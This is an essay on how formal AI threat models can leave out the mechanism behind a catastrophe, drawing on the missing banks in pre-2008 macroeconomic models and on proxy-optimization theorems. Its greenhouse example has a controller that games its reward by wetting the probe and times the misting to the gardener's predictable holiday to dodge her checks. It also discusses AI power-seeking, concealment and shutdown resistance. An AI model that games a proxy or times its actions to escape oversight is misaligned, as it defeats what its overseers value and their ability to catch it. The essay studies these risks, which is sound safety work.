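# How formal AI threat models can leave out the mechanism that causes catastrophe

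## What a formal threat model is and how it can leave out a cause

A formal threat model, in AI safety, is a mathematical description of actors, their choices and the resulting outcomes, which researchers use to argue that an AI system could or could not cause great harm. The actors may be one AI system and the person who can switch it off, or several companies racing one another. The result is usually a theorem or computation showing that, under certain assumptions, a given kind of system will, for example, resist shutdown or defer to its user. These models are far simpler than the systems they represent, which is normally fine. It becomes a problem when the simplification leaves out the mechanism, meaning the chain of causes that would lead to the harm. Economists had this problem in the 2008 financial crisis, because their standard models did not include banks.

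A threat model is a story of how a particular risk plays out, according to *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. It need not be mathematical. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, requires a threat model to combine a development model of how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, here just a powerful AI system) with a risk model of how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* summarizes a 2022 survey of the field by the laboratory's safety team and uses these two parts to state what the team agreed on. In the development model, companies scale up large neural networks and fine-tune them on human feedback, with few further basic inventions. In the risk model, training leaves a system with a goal that nobody intended.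 The system seeks power to reach that goal and hides that it is doing so, and society responds too weakly to the warnings.

Formal work has tended to cover only the second half. *Threat Model Literature Review* lists strengths and weaknesses for each threat model it surveys. For a prominent argument that power-seeking AI will permanently disempower humanity, the strengths include theorems that formalize parts of the argument, and the weaknesses include the lack of a development model to explain how such a system arose. Shah makes the same criticism of the threat model in which an AI maximizes a fixed goal, and adds that without a development model, nobody can say how likely a real AGI is to fit the description.

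### A greenhouse with a moisture probe

A small invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary of these models. A computer runs the sprinkler in a greenhouse. The *state* is whether the soil is dry or moist each morning. The computer then takes an *action*, either watering or waiting. Watered soil is moist that day and the next morning. Moist soil left unwatered stays moist that day but is dry by the next morning. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. Here it gives one point for every day on which a probe in the soil reads "moist" and subtracts 0.2 points for each watering. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do in every state, such as "water when dry, wait when moist", and an *optimal policy* is one that earns the most reward possible.

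The gardener wants a living crop, not points. Her *utility function* gives each whole outcome a number according to how much she wants it. It might give 10 to a living crop after ten days and 0 to a dead one. The plants die after five dry days in a row. The probe reading is a *proxy*, a simplified measure that the computer optimizes in place of what she values.

With only those two actions in the model, the proxy works well. The optimal policy waters every other day, and the plants live. A theorist could prove this and conclude that the controller is safe. But a third action becomes possible if a mist nozzle hangs near the probe. For 0.05 points, the computer can then wet the probe and leave the soil dry.

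| Policy, starting from dry soil | Points in ten days | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| Wait every day | 0 | dead |
| Water every day | 8.0 | alive |
| Water when dry, wait when moist | 9.0 | alive |
| Mist the probe every day | 9.5 | dead |

The optimal policy now kills the crop within the first week. The earlier proof was valid, but its conclusion depended on the theorist having left the nozzle off the list of actions.

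### When a simplification does no harm

A model does not have to include everything. As the economist Paul Krugman points out in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, the only exact model of the world's weather is the weather itself, and leaving things out can be how one finds the cause. He describes an experiment by Dave Fultz, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, who put a pan of water on a slowly rotating turntable and wrapped a heating element around the rim. The pan reproduced the Earth's spin and the temperature difference between equator and poles, but it had no mountains, oceans or seasons. The experiment showed that the basic pattern of the weather does not need mountains, because the water still formed a steady flow like the trade winds, shifting eddies like storms, and a fast ribbon like the jet stream.

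Philosophers of science call this kind of simplification idealization, which Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* separates two practices that often occur together. The first is leaving out properties that seem irrelevant, as when an astronomer tracks the planets' positions and ignores everything else about them. The second is adding something false on purpose, such as frictionless ice or an all-knowing consumer, because the true version is too hard to handle. A model simple enough to yield proofs or computations is *tractable*, and theorists will give up a good deal of realism to make a model tractable.

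*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* reports a common test of whether an idealization is harmless, which is to replace the false assumption with the true one and see whether the predictions change much. One version of the model behind Boyle's law for gases passes this test. It assumes that gas molecules never collide, and although they do, the collisions make no difference to the result at low pressure.

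The price of water in the greenhouse is also a harmless idealization at first. When the only actions are watering and waiting, watering every other day is optimal at any price between 0 and 2 points, so a modeller's guess of 0.2 doesn't need to be accurate. Once the model includes the nozzle, the price matters a great deal, because misting is better only while it costs less than half as much as watering. Whether an idealization is harmless therefore depends on the question and on the rest of the model, and this can change when somebody adds a part.

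Some philosophers doubt that anyone can carry out this kind of check. If justifying an idealization means working back to a complete description of the world, nobody will ever manage it, and Angela Potochnik has argued that scientists mostly do not try. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that a complete description is out of reach but deny that this matters much, because physicists check a model against a somewhat less idealized one. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom ignored relativity. A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld included relativity, recovered Bohr's results for slow electrons, and also explained fine detail in the hydrogen spectrum, though he knew nothing of what goes on inside a proton. Comparison with a somewhat less idealized model seems the right standard for threat models too. Researchers can add one omitted mechanism and solve the model again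 without a complete theory of AI.

Assumptions of perfection need particular care. Physicists can reason about frictionless ice because a puck on real ice behaves more like the ideal one as friction falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, in general, for conclusions about an ideal case to carry over to a real system, the system's behaviour must approach the ideal behaviour as the system approaches the ideal. It adds that this condition sometimes fails.

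Suppose the gardener inspects the soil every evening and cancels the day's point whenever she finds dry soil under a wet probe. If she never misses a case, misting never earns a point. If she misses cases at random, misting is still not worthwhile unless she catches fewer than one in twenty. Assuming that she never errs is therefore a safe simplification for a gardener who catches 96 per cent of cases and misses the rest at random. It is not safe for a gardener who catches everything for fifty weeks and then goes on holiday for two, although she also catches about 96 per cent. If the controller has access to her calendar, its optimal policy is to mist through the holiday, and the crop dies. This happens because the controller can predict when she will miss, not because she misses often.

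Even gross falsehoods may be acceptable in a model used to show that something is possible. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, discuss the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists introduced in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Many biologists then thought that this restraint must have evolved for the good of the species. In the game, "hawks" escalate a fight and "doves" retreat from one. When the harm from injury outweighs the value of the prize, a mixture of the two is stable, even though selection acts only on individuals. The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and pairs off at random, which describes no real animal. Rohwer and Rice argue that this does not matter, because the model is used to answer a "how possibly" question, namely whether individual selection could produce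 restraint. It cannot show what did produce restraint in red deer. Many formal threat models are best read in the same way. A proof that an AI system could come to resist shutdown is useful, but forecasting whether one will requires further evidence about how people build such systems.

### What development economists could not model

Modellers sometimes leave something out because the available mathematics can't represent it, not because they choose to. Krugman's essay describes a case in which this set a field back several decades. In the 1940s and 1950s, a group of economists argued that poor countries could be trapped in poverty. In 1943, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 underemployed farm workers into a large shoe factory. On its own, the factory would probably lose money, since too few people could afford its shoes. If many industries modernized together, their better-paid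 workers would buy one another's goods, and all the industries could prosper.

The argument depends on economies of scale, meaning that large factories produce more cheaply than small ones. Economies of scale tend to produce firms big enough to influence prices. Economists at the time knew how to model markets without such firms, but had no general way to model markets with them. As the standard of rigour rose, the idea dropped out of the literature, though nobody had refuted it. By the 1970s, when Krugman was a student, it seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless".

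Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published the formal version in 1989, and it is short. In Krugman's simplified form, with numbers added here for illustration, each good has 100 workers available. Using traditional methods, each worker makes one unit, which sells for 1. A modern factory needs 30 workers to start production, plus half a worker for each unit, and must pay a wage of 1.3 instead of the traditional 1. A lone modern factory can sell 100 units, the size of the existing market. It needs 80 workers, pays them 104 and takes in 100, so it loses money and nobody builds it. If every industry modernizes at once, each employs all 100 of its workers, makes 140 units, pays 130 in wages and takes in 140. Both situations sustain themselves, and the country may be in either.

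Removing economies of scale from the model means removing the 30 workers of fixed overhead. The lone factory then needs 50 workers, pays them 65 and takes in 100, so it is profitable straight away and there is no trap. Changing the numbers cannot bring the trap back, because without the overhead a modern factory is profitable alone exactly when it is profitable alongside other modern factories. An economist who worked only with such models would have found the whole theory silly, and Krugman says many did, on the grounds that firms will simply adopt modern technology if it is better.

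Krugman compares the episode to European maps of Africa. Early maps relied on travellers' tales and showed Timbuktu and the River Niger alongside men with mouths in their stomachs. As mapmakers began to demand measurements, they removed real cities and rivers from the interior along with the monsters.

Krugman nevertheless sides with the modellers. Albert Hirschman and others who gave up on formal models wrote stimulating books but, in Krugman's view, led their followers into a dead end. A verbal argument also made the trap sound inevitable, whereas the equations show that it arises only for some values, such as a modern wage between 1.25 and 1.4 in the example above. Krugman doubts that the lost decades were avoidable, even though the 1989 model looks as if someone could have written it in 1955. That reading is rather fatalistic. Even if he is right, economists of the 1960s could have listed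 what they had dropped for lack of technique separately from what they had dropped because it did not matter. Nobody had a result that justified leaving out economies of scale, as Fultz had for leaving out the mountains.

### Four ways to miss a cause

The simplest way a model can leave out a cause is to have no part that represents it, as when a family's budget for the year has no line for car repairs. The greenhouse without a nozzle and the economy without economies of scale have the same kind of gap. Rechecking the algebra will not reveal it. Someone has to bring knowledge from outside the model, like the Norwegian meteorologists in Krugman's essay who realized in 1919 that folk wisdom about clouds and storms had been right.

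A threat model can instead include a part but assume that it works perfectly. For example, an office evacuation plan may include a fire alarm and assume that it will ring. This is harder to notice than a missing part, because a reader who checks whether the plan covers alarms will find that it does. The gardener who never misses a dry bed is another example.

A modeller can also describe a part correctly, including its faults, and then lose its effect while solving the model. If a town sizes its drains by average monthly rainfall, the averaging removes a cloudburst that is in the records. The gardener's holiday disappears in the same way when a modeller enters it as a catch rate of 96 per cent. Linearization, which replaces a model's equations with straight-line approximations near its normal state, can remove effects that occur only far from that state.

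Lastly, the modeller can enter the disaster as a probability without modelling what causes it. For example, a homeowner might assume a one-in-300 chance of fire each year. That may be all she needs to decide how much to pay for insurance, but it will not help her decide whether to replace the wiring, because the calculation leaves out how the wiring affects the chance of fire.

All four can make a model too alarming as easily as too reassuring, depending on whether the missing part causes harm or prevents it. The greenhouse model with the nozzle and no gardener predicts a dead crop, but that prediction is an artefact if a real gardener drops in at unpredictable times and catches even one case in ten. Luo and Chua cite the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect does not count as genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. The greenhouse model also leaves out how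 the controller got its policy. "Optimal" means the best of all possible policies, but a controller that learned by trial and error while the nozzle was disconnected may never have tried misting, or may have learned something worse that the table does not list.

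## Macroeconomic models before 2008 and the missing banks

In the years before 2008, the standard models for studying monetary policy were dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. Most of them had no banks, so a banking collapse could not cause a recession in them. In 2008, a banking collapse helped cause the worst recession in the United States since the 1930s. Economists already had theories of bank runs and several DSGE models that included lending, so the omission wasn't simply an oversight. Some prominent modellers still defend the choice to concentrate on other things.

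### The parts of a DSGE model

A DSGE model describes a whole economy in a set of equations. It is *dynamic* because it follows the economy from quarter to quarter, *stochastic* because random shocks affect the economy, and *general equilibrium* because all the markets have to fit together, so that total spending, for instance, equals total output. *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (Smets and Wouters, 2007) fitted such a model to American data from 1966 to 2004. The model has fourteen equations for fourteen quantities, such as output, wages, inflation and the interest rate. According to Karl Whelan's lecture slides, *The Smets-Wouters Model* (2016), the European Central Bank and other central banks have used models like it for policy analysis.

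The households in the model all have the same preferences, plan over an infinite future, and choose how much to work, spend and save. With the published estimates filled in, their spending follows roughly this rule, leaving aside a term for hours worked:

consumption now = 0.41 × consumption last quarter + 0.59 × consumption expected next quarter − 0.12 × (real interest rate + risk premium)

Consumption here is measured as a percentage deviation from the economy's normal growth path, and the real interest rate is the central bank's rate minus expected inflation. The first term represents habit, since people who spent a lot last quarter are slow to cut back. If the quarterly real interest rate rises by one percentage point for one quarter, households spend 0.12 per cent less if their expectations stay the same.

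Firms hire workers, rent capital from the households and set prices. Only about a third of firms, picked at random, can rethink their price in any quarter, and wages are similarly sticky. This stickiness is why monetary policy matters in the model. When demand falls, most firms cannot respond with a lower price, so they produce less.

The central bank sets its interest rate by a rule. If inflation stays one point above normal, the bank eventually raises the rate by about two points, moving roughly a fifth of the way there each quarter. It also responds to the gap between actual output and the output the economy would produce if prices and wages were flexible.

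Seven kinds of random shock disturb this system, including shocks to productivity, government spending and the interest rate. Households and firms have *rational expectations*, meaning they forecast the future using the model's own equations and are right on average, so they cannot all believe for years that house prices only go up.

The model did well at ordinary forecasting. Smets and Wouters compared its forecasts for 1990 to 2004 with those of purely statistical methods. The model roughly matched the best of them one quarter ahead and did considerably better over longer horizons, up to three years. A central banker who wanted to know the effect of a small rise in interest rates had good reason to use it.

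### Where a bank would go

In a real economy, much of what households save reaches firms through banks and other lenders. A bank borrows from households at one rate and lends to firms at a higher one. In the Smets-Wouters model, households own the capital and rent it directly to firms, with no bank in between.

The model does have something in that position, the risk premium in the spending rule. Smets and Wouters define it as a wedge between the central bank's interest rate and the return on households' assets. When it rises, households spend less, capital loses value and firms invest less, much as in a credit crunch.

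But only random shocks can move the premium in the model. After a shock the premium fades, and published estimates imply that about a fifth of the change remains after one quarter and a twentieth after two. House prices could halve and every borrower could default without affecting it. A real bank that had lost money would charge more for loans or stop lending, which would cause further losses. *On the Structural Interpretation of the Smets-Wouters “Risk Premium” Shock* (Fisher, 2014) shows that the shock can be interpreted as a sudden demand for safe assets such as short-term government debt. Under that interpretation, the model can trace the effects of a flight to safety but can't explain why one would start.

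Adding a bank to these models would not have helped much, because they also assumed that everyone is alike and fully insured. Under those assumptions, the bank's owners, depositors and borrowers are in effect the same people, so a loss to the bank is just a loss to the average household. The economist Joseph Stiglitz makes this objection to models with a single representative household in *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* (2017), where he asks, "Who is supposed to lend to whom?" Debts between households cancel out in such a model, and bankruptcy cannot occur.

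The best-known remark about this gap comes from William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 2009 to 2018. In *Hey, Economist! Outgoing New York Fed President Bill Dudley on FOMC Preparation* (2018), an interview on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, he observed that "the big DSGE model" had no finance sector. A financial collapse that brought down the rest of the economy therefore "wasn't an actual possibility" in the major models that some economists were using for forecasts. The remark has circulated in a stronger form under headlines such as *Shocking Confession*, from David Stockman's Contra Corner, according to which Dudley admitted that the Federal Reserve had fought the crisis with a model that contained no financial sector.

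He did not say that the Federal Reserve had relied on such a model in the crisis. The Federal Reserve Board's main model, FRB/US, was not a DSGE model, although it too represented finance mostly through interest rates and asset prices. Dudley had made a related complaint four years earlier in a speech, *Economics at the Federal Reserve Banks* (2014), saying that economists still lacked well-developed models with a realistic financial sector.

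### How a loss of 3 forces a sale of 57

A bank's equity is what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has equity of 5, so its assets are 20 times its equity. Suppose its regulator or lenders will not accept a ratio above 20, and loans worth 3 then go bad.

| | Assets | Debts | Equity | Assets divided by equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 95 | 5 | 20 |
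| After losing 3 | 97 | 95 | 2 | 48.5 |
| After selling 57 to repay debt | 40 | 38 | 2 | 20 |

With equity of 2 the bank can hold assets of only 40, so it has to sell 57, which is nineteen times what it lost. Its only alternative is to sell new shares. Raising 2.85 and using the money to repay debt would bring the ratio back to 20 without selling any assets. The mechanism therefore depends on new equity being hard to raise. It often is in a crisis, because investors suspect that a bank that needs money urgently has further undisclosed losses.

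If only this bank is selling, it can probably find buyers at close to the normal price. But if many banks hold similar assets and have all taken losses, the most knowledgeable buyers are selling too, and the price drops in what economists call a *fire sale*. The lower price also reduces the value of everything the bank still holds. If prices fall by 1 per cent before the bank has sold anything, it loses another 0.97, its equity falls to 1.03, and it has to sell about 75 instead of 57. A fall of slightly more than 2 per cent leaves it with no equity. Other banks that hold the same assets take the same losses, even if they never made a bad loan.

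A bank can also fail without any bad loans. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of how this happens. In a version with invented numbers, a hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank puts the money into projects that pay 2 per unit after two years but return only 1 if the bank cancels them after one year. Some depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows who, so the bank promises 1.2 to anyone who withdraws after a year. If 25 people do, the bank cancels projects worth 30, and the remaining 70 grow to 140. Each of the 75 patient depositors gets about 1.87, which is more than they would have received by withdrawing early.

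Now suppose the patient depositors expect a rush to withdraw. If all 100 ask for their money after a year, the bank can raise only 100, which pays the first 83 in the queue and leaves almost nothing for the rest. Once a depositor expects more than about two-thirds of the others to withdraw, withdrawing beats waiting. Expectations of calm and of a run are therefore both self-fulfilling. Deposit insurance removes the possibility of a run, since a depositor who is sure of being paid has no reason to hurry.

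The United States had deposit insurance in 2008, but it did not cover the lenders who pulled out their money. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2017), in *On DSGE Models*, attribute the crisis to a run on *shadow banks*, meaning investment banks, money market funds, mortgage companies and other firms that did the work of banks but were not subject to the rules for deposit-taking banks. These firms funded long-term assets with short-term loans, which they had to keep renewing.

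Christiano and colleagues give an example of how a small fall in asset values can make such a run possible. Shadow banks have assets worth 120 and debts of 100. Even at fire-sale prices the assets would cover the debts, so lenders have no reason to panic. House prices then fall, reducing the value of the assets to 110. The shadow banks are still solvent if their lenders renew the loans. But if the lenders refuse, a fire sale would bring in only 95, and the last lenders in the queue would lose money.

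### Why the usual method of solution would have hidden a crisis

Even if somebody had put all of this into a DSGE model in 2006, solving the model would probably have removed it, because modellers at the time usually linearized their equations. In a linear approximation, a shock three times as large has exactly three times the effect.

The straight line is exact until losses exceed the bank's equity. A loss of 1 forces the bank in the table to sell 19, and a loss of 3 forces it to sell 57. After a loss of 6, the line gives a sale of 114, but the bank has only 94 in assets left and is bankrupt.

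A linear approximation leaves out the run entirely. Suppose the shadow banks have assets of 120 and debts of 100, and, for simplicity, that a fire sale always knocks 15 off the value of the assets. If the assets lose 3, a fire sale would still bring in 102, which covers the debts, so no run can start. If they lose 9, it would bring in only 96, and a run can start. But a linear approximation depends only on what happens very close to the normal state, where a small change in asset values has no effect on the chance of a run. It therefore predicts that a loss of 9 has no effect either.

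According to Christiano and colleagues, modellers linearized because the approximation seemed very accurate for shocks of the size seen in the United States since the Second World War, because it gave access to a large set of statistical tools, and because computers could not handle large nonlinear models. As an exception, they mention that in 2006 Lawrence Christiano and Joshua Davis estimated a model of the Great Depression and found that the linear approximation was significantly wrong for shocks of that size. Economists could therefore have known two years before the crisis that the method was unsafe for modelling a collapse.

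### The models that did include lending

Several DSGE models from before the crisis included some finance. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, built the most influential of these with Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist in 1999. Its main idea is that a lender must pay to check whether a borrower who fails to repay is telling the truth, so loans are more expensive when the borrower has less of its own money at stake. Suppose a firm owns a factory worth 100 and owes 50. If the factory's value falls by 10 per cent, the firm's stake falls by 20 per cent, from 50 to 40. Loans become more expensive, the firm invests less, and as other firms do the same, the value of factories falls further. Economists call this loop the *financial accelerator*.

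The friction in this model is between the lender and the firm. The lender spreads its money over many firms, charges enough to cover defaults and always breaks even. So the model has something like a bank, but it cannot lose its equity or suffer a run.

In 2003, Christiano, Roberto Motto and Massimo Rostagno put a banking system and the financial accelerator into a DSGE model to study why the Great Depression was so deep and so long. In 2005, Matteo Iacoviello published a model in which the value of housing limits how much people can borrow. The standard policy models mostly left out financial frictions. But the former Federal Reserve governor Kevin Warsh wrote in a Hoover Institution paper that even the latest DSGE models did not include a financial sector, which is wrong as a statement about the whole literature. A 2009 Minneapolis Fed essay made the more accurate criticism that few models,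 if any, combined financial frictions with frictions in pricing and the labour market.

### What forecasters expected

Federal Reserve officials did think about a fall in house prices. The presentation materials from the Fed's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005) show that staff briefed the committee in June 2005 on whether housing was overvalued. In 2007 Frederic Mishkin, then a Fed governor, used the FRB/US model to simulate a 20 per cent fall in real house prices and concluded that prompt interest rate cuts could offset much of the damage.

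A rough calculation shows why a model without fragile banks predicts only a mild downturn when house prices fall. American homes were worth about 22 trillion dollars in 2006, so a 20 per cent fall in prices destroys about 4.4 trillion dollars of wealth. If households cut their yearly spending by 4 cents for every dollar they lose, a typical assumption, spending falls by about 180 billion dollars, or 1.3 per cent of a 14 trillion dollar economy, before the central bank responds.

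The actual fall in real house prices was larger, about 40 per cent on the CoreLogic index, according to the business paper CNYBJ. Doubling the fall in the calculation doubles the loss of spending to about 2.5 per cent. But American output fell by about 4 per cent over eighteen months, when it would normally have grown by 3 or 4 per cent, even though the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate nearly to zero. Misjudging house prices therefore explains only part of the error. A larger part came from leaving out the link between mortgage losses and the supply of credit. Stiglitz describes policymakers making the same mistake. They reasoned that even a large crisis in subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers) would do limited harm because the risks were spread so widely.

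Forecasts were still optimistic well into the crisis. In June 2008, three months after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed, most members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee expected the economy to grow by 2.0 to 2.8 per cent during 2009 and unemployment to be 5.3 to 5.8 per cent at the end of that year. Instead, the economy ended 2009 about the same size as it started, and unemployment was about 10 per cent.

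These forecasts combined several models with much personal judgement, so DSGE models alone aren't to blame for their errors. Whelan points out that the major central banks all had departments that monitored banks and financial markets, and that these missed the danger too. He also doubts that adding a better financial sector would make these models useful warning systems, because simple linear models are poor at capturing rare disasters. Christiano and colleagues accept that the models failed to show how vulnerable the economy had become. In their view, this was part of a broader failure, since hardly anyone had noticed how large the shadow banks were or how easily their lenders could run.

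### The dispute over why banks were left out

Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons why modellers did not emphasize finance. First, postwar recessions in the United States and Western Europe had not seemed closely tied to financial trouble. Hundreds of American savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, the stock market crashed in 1987 and technology shares collapsed in 2001, but none of this did much harm to the wider economy. Second, the financial frictions modellers had tried made little difference. The financial accelerator has only a modest effect on how the model economy responds to shocks, and when two economists compared models with and without such frictions in 2013, the frictions did not substantially improve the fit.

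The second reason is weaker than it looks. Christiano and colleagues cite three studies for it, but only one, by Narayana Kocherlakota in 2000, appeared before the crisis. All three concern frictions between lenders and borrowers, so they are not evidence that a run on the lenders themselves would be harmless.

The first reason has a similar problem. Smets and Wouters decided which frictions mattered by removing them one at a time and checking how much worse the model fitted the data. That is a sensible test, but their data contained no general banking panic, so adding fragile banks to the model could hardly have improved the fit. Stiglitz argues that it hardly matters whether the economy grows by 3.1 or 3.2 per cent next year, and that economists should judge a model mainly on deep downturns, because those do the most damage to people's lives.

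Stiglitz accepts simplification but argues that the modellers simplified in the wrong places. They modelled price-setting in detail and left out banks, although without banks there would presumably be no central bank to set interest rates. Some defenders reply that nobody designed the models for a once-in-a-century flood. Stiglitz compares the modellers to a doctor who turns away a seriously ill patient because he only treats colds. He also says the models implied that a crisis like that of 2008 could not happen. That is true of the core models, but it is a reason for concern only if somebody used them to judge whether a crisis could happen. A model can be useful for predicting the effects of a small change in interest rates even if it can't be used to assess whether the banks are sound.

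Christiano and colleagues answer him by calling people who dislike DSGE models dilettantes. They argue that policy questions involve opposing forces, which only a quantitative model can weigh. In their own example, the result depends on the shadow banks' assets fetching 95 in a fire sale rather than, say, 101. That price depends on who else can buy and what has happened to the rest of the economy, and they doubt that anyone could estimate it without a DSGE model. This is a fair point about what critics need to supply, but it supports the fire-sale models economists built after the crisis more than the models they had in 2007.

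Simon Wren-Lewis, an Oxford macroeconomist, puts more of the blame on method. In *Ending the Microfoundations Hegemony* (2018), he argues that the leading journals came to accept only models with *microfoundations*, in which every equation follows from the choices of optimizing households and firms. Older econometric models could include a relationship that the data supported, even if nobody had yet derived it from theory. He thinks that if economists had also kept working on those models, they would have paid far more attention to how the supply of credit affects consumer spending. Under the stricter standard, researchers tended to choose facts to explain that they could already derive from theory.

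The standard was also less strict in practice than it sounds. In the Smets-Wouters model, firms that cannot rethink their price raise it partly in line with past inflation, which helps the model match the persistence of inflation in the data. Whelan calls the model "quite ad hoc" in many ways and finds it hard to argue that such features really have microfoundations. Modellers evidently accepted rough assumptions when these improved the fit to post-war data, which a rough treatment of banks would not have done.

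Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs was already 25 years old in 2008, whereas the development economists in Krugman's essay had an idea that nobody could yet write down as a model. Before the crisis, economists could not yet solve a large model of the economy that included bank runs, but they could have used Diamond and Dybvig's small model to ask which firms were borrowing short and lending long without deposit insurance.

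## Models in which an agent maximizes an imperfect proxy

In several well-known formal threat models, disaster follows almost whenever a capable system optimizes an imperfect proxy. The standard macroeconomic models of 2007, by contrast, could not produce a banking crisis. The threat models build on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law doesn't specify how much harm follows. Targeting a measure can make it a bad measure and still leave everyone better off than before, so each model needs a further assumption to produce a catastrophe rather than a disappointing result.

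### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a person who uses a robot to improve the world. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature she cares about, and she wants more of every feature. Each feature has a lower bound, and a cost constraint represents limited resources, so beyond some point, more of one feature means less of another. Since she can't write down everything she wants, she gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value forever.

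Their example is a website that ranks posts. True utility is the sum of four quantities the designer cares about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose, with numbers added here, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true utility of 16. As the ranking program shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, which it reaches when all four features equal 5. The proxy can still increase, so the program continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. True utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

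Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every ignored feature ends at its lower bound. If an ignored feature were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to improve a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the process would not have settled. They call this result unsurprising and add that it "may not even be suboptimal", since the person might be happy to trade the ignored features away.

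Their second theorem is more alarming. For any level of utility, however low, optimization eventually pushes true utility to that level or below if the lower bound of an ignored feature is low enough. The theorem requires a condition called Compactness. Roughly, for any minimum level of utility, changing the world far enough in any one direction must always lead to a state that is either infeasible or below that minimum.

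### The lower bound decides whether there is a disaster

The philosopher Sven Neth examines this condition with a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). True utility is the sum of two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), but the proxy is x alone because beauty is hard to measure. Resources allow any state in which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. The best allowed state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only x lowers y to 0, which allows 2^x to reach 19, so x ends at about 4.25.

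The first two rows below are Neth's cases. The last two change only the lower bound on beauty.

| Starting point (x, y) | Lower bound on y | True utility at the start | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | −10 | 6 | −5.7 |
| (3, 3) | −100 | 6 | −95.7 |

The same optimizer with the same proxy causes a moderate loss, a small gain or a disaster, depending on where the world starts and how far beauty can fall. The theorem assumes a lower bound but doesn't explain why it should be low, which depends on facts about the world that differ from case to case. The oxygen in a room can fall far enough to kill everyone in it, but a website with no diversity is only dull. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, the lower bound is in effect zero. The constraint squares each feature, so a negative score for diversity would use up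 attention just as a positive one does, and pushing diversity below zero would not improve the proxy.

Neth therefore finds Compactness too weak, since it holds in the second row, where optimizing the proxy does good. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. Every feasible state meets a standard set below that value, and the feasible states stretch to infinity, so Compactness fails. But a lower bound on utility doesn't make a proxy safe. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve, which keeps utility between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its rank and the optimizer ends in the same corner as before, yet Compactness now fails.

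Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum in every affordable state that is best for the person, so optimizing the proxy can never reach the best state. Under *Actual Balance*, some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then leaves the person worse off than today. With a lower bound of 0, the start at (2, 2) fails Actual Balance, but the start at (3, 3) satisfies it because no affordable state without beauty scores above 4.25.

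Actual Balance is a better condition, though it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The first theorem already establishes where the optimizer will end up, and Actual Balance adds that this outcome is worse than the present. But people can check the condition for a particular proxy. In Neth's example, a university department maximizes its number of publications. Its members can ask whether any number of papers would make up for every paper being insignificant. If not, they should expect the proxy to fail eventually. They still won't know how badly, since Actual Balance holds in the first row of the table as well as the last.

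The disasters in the last two rows also require an optimizer that keeps going when its proxy score is already close to the maximum. Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 raises happiness by only 0.07, and lowering it from −10 to −100 adds less than 0.0001. If the optimizer stops 1 per cent short of the highest possible proxy score and gives up no more beauty than it needs to, beauty ends at about −0.8 and true utility at about 3.5, even if the lower bound is −100. True utility started at 6, so this is a real loss but not a catastrophe.

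In this example, leaving beauty out of the proxy altogether does far more damage than giving it the wrong weight. A proxy that gives beauty only a nineteenth of the weight it gives happiness is badly wrong, but its optimizer stops at y = 0 with a utility of 4.25, even if the lower bound is −100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under relaxed assumptions, every gain on the proxy can be a real gain if the robot leaves all the ignored features unchanged. The person can also avoid the problem by revising the proxy often enough, provided the robot works slowly and doesn't waste resources. Neth objects that these remedies require the person to measure or protect the same features she left out because she couldn't measure them. Neth more modestly suggests that optimization stop when things start to get worse, which requires somebody to notice and a system that people can switch off.

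### A proxy that is wrong about a single state

A proxy can also leave nothing out and still contain a mistake. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models a world with a finite number of states. Humans give each state a value between 0 and 1, and training gives the agent its own value function. Developers deploy the agent if the two functions disagree on at most a set fraction of states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's function *catastrophic* if expected human value falls to that of the worst state as the agent optimizes the function ever more powerfully. This has to happen from every starting point and for every method of optimization.

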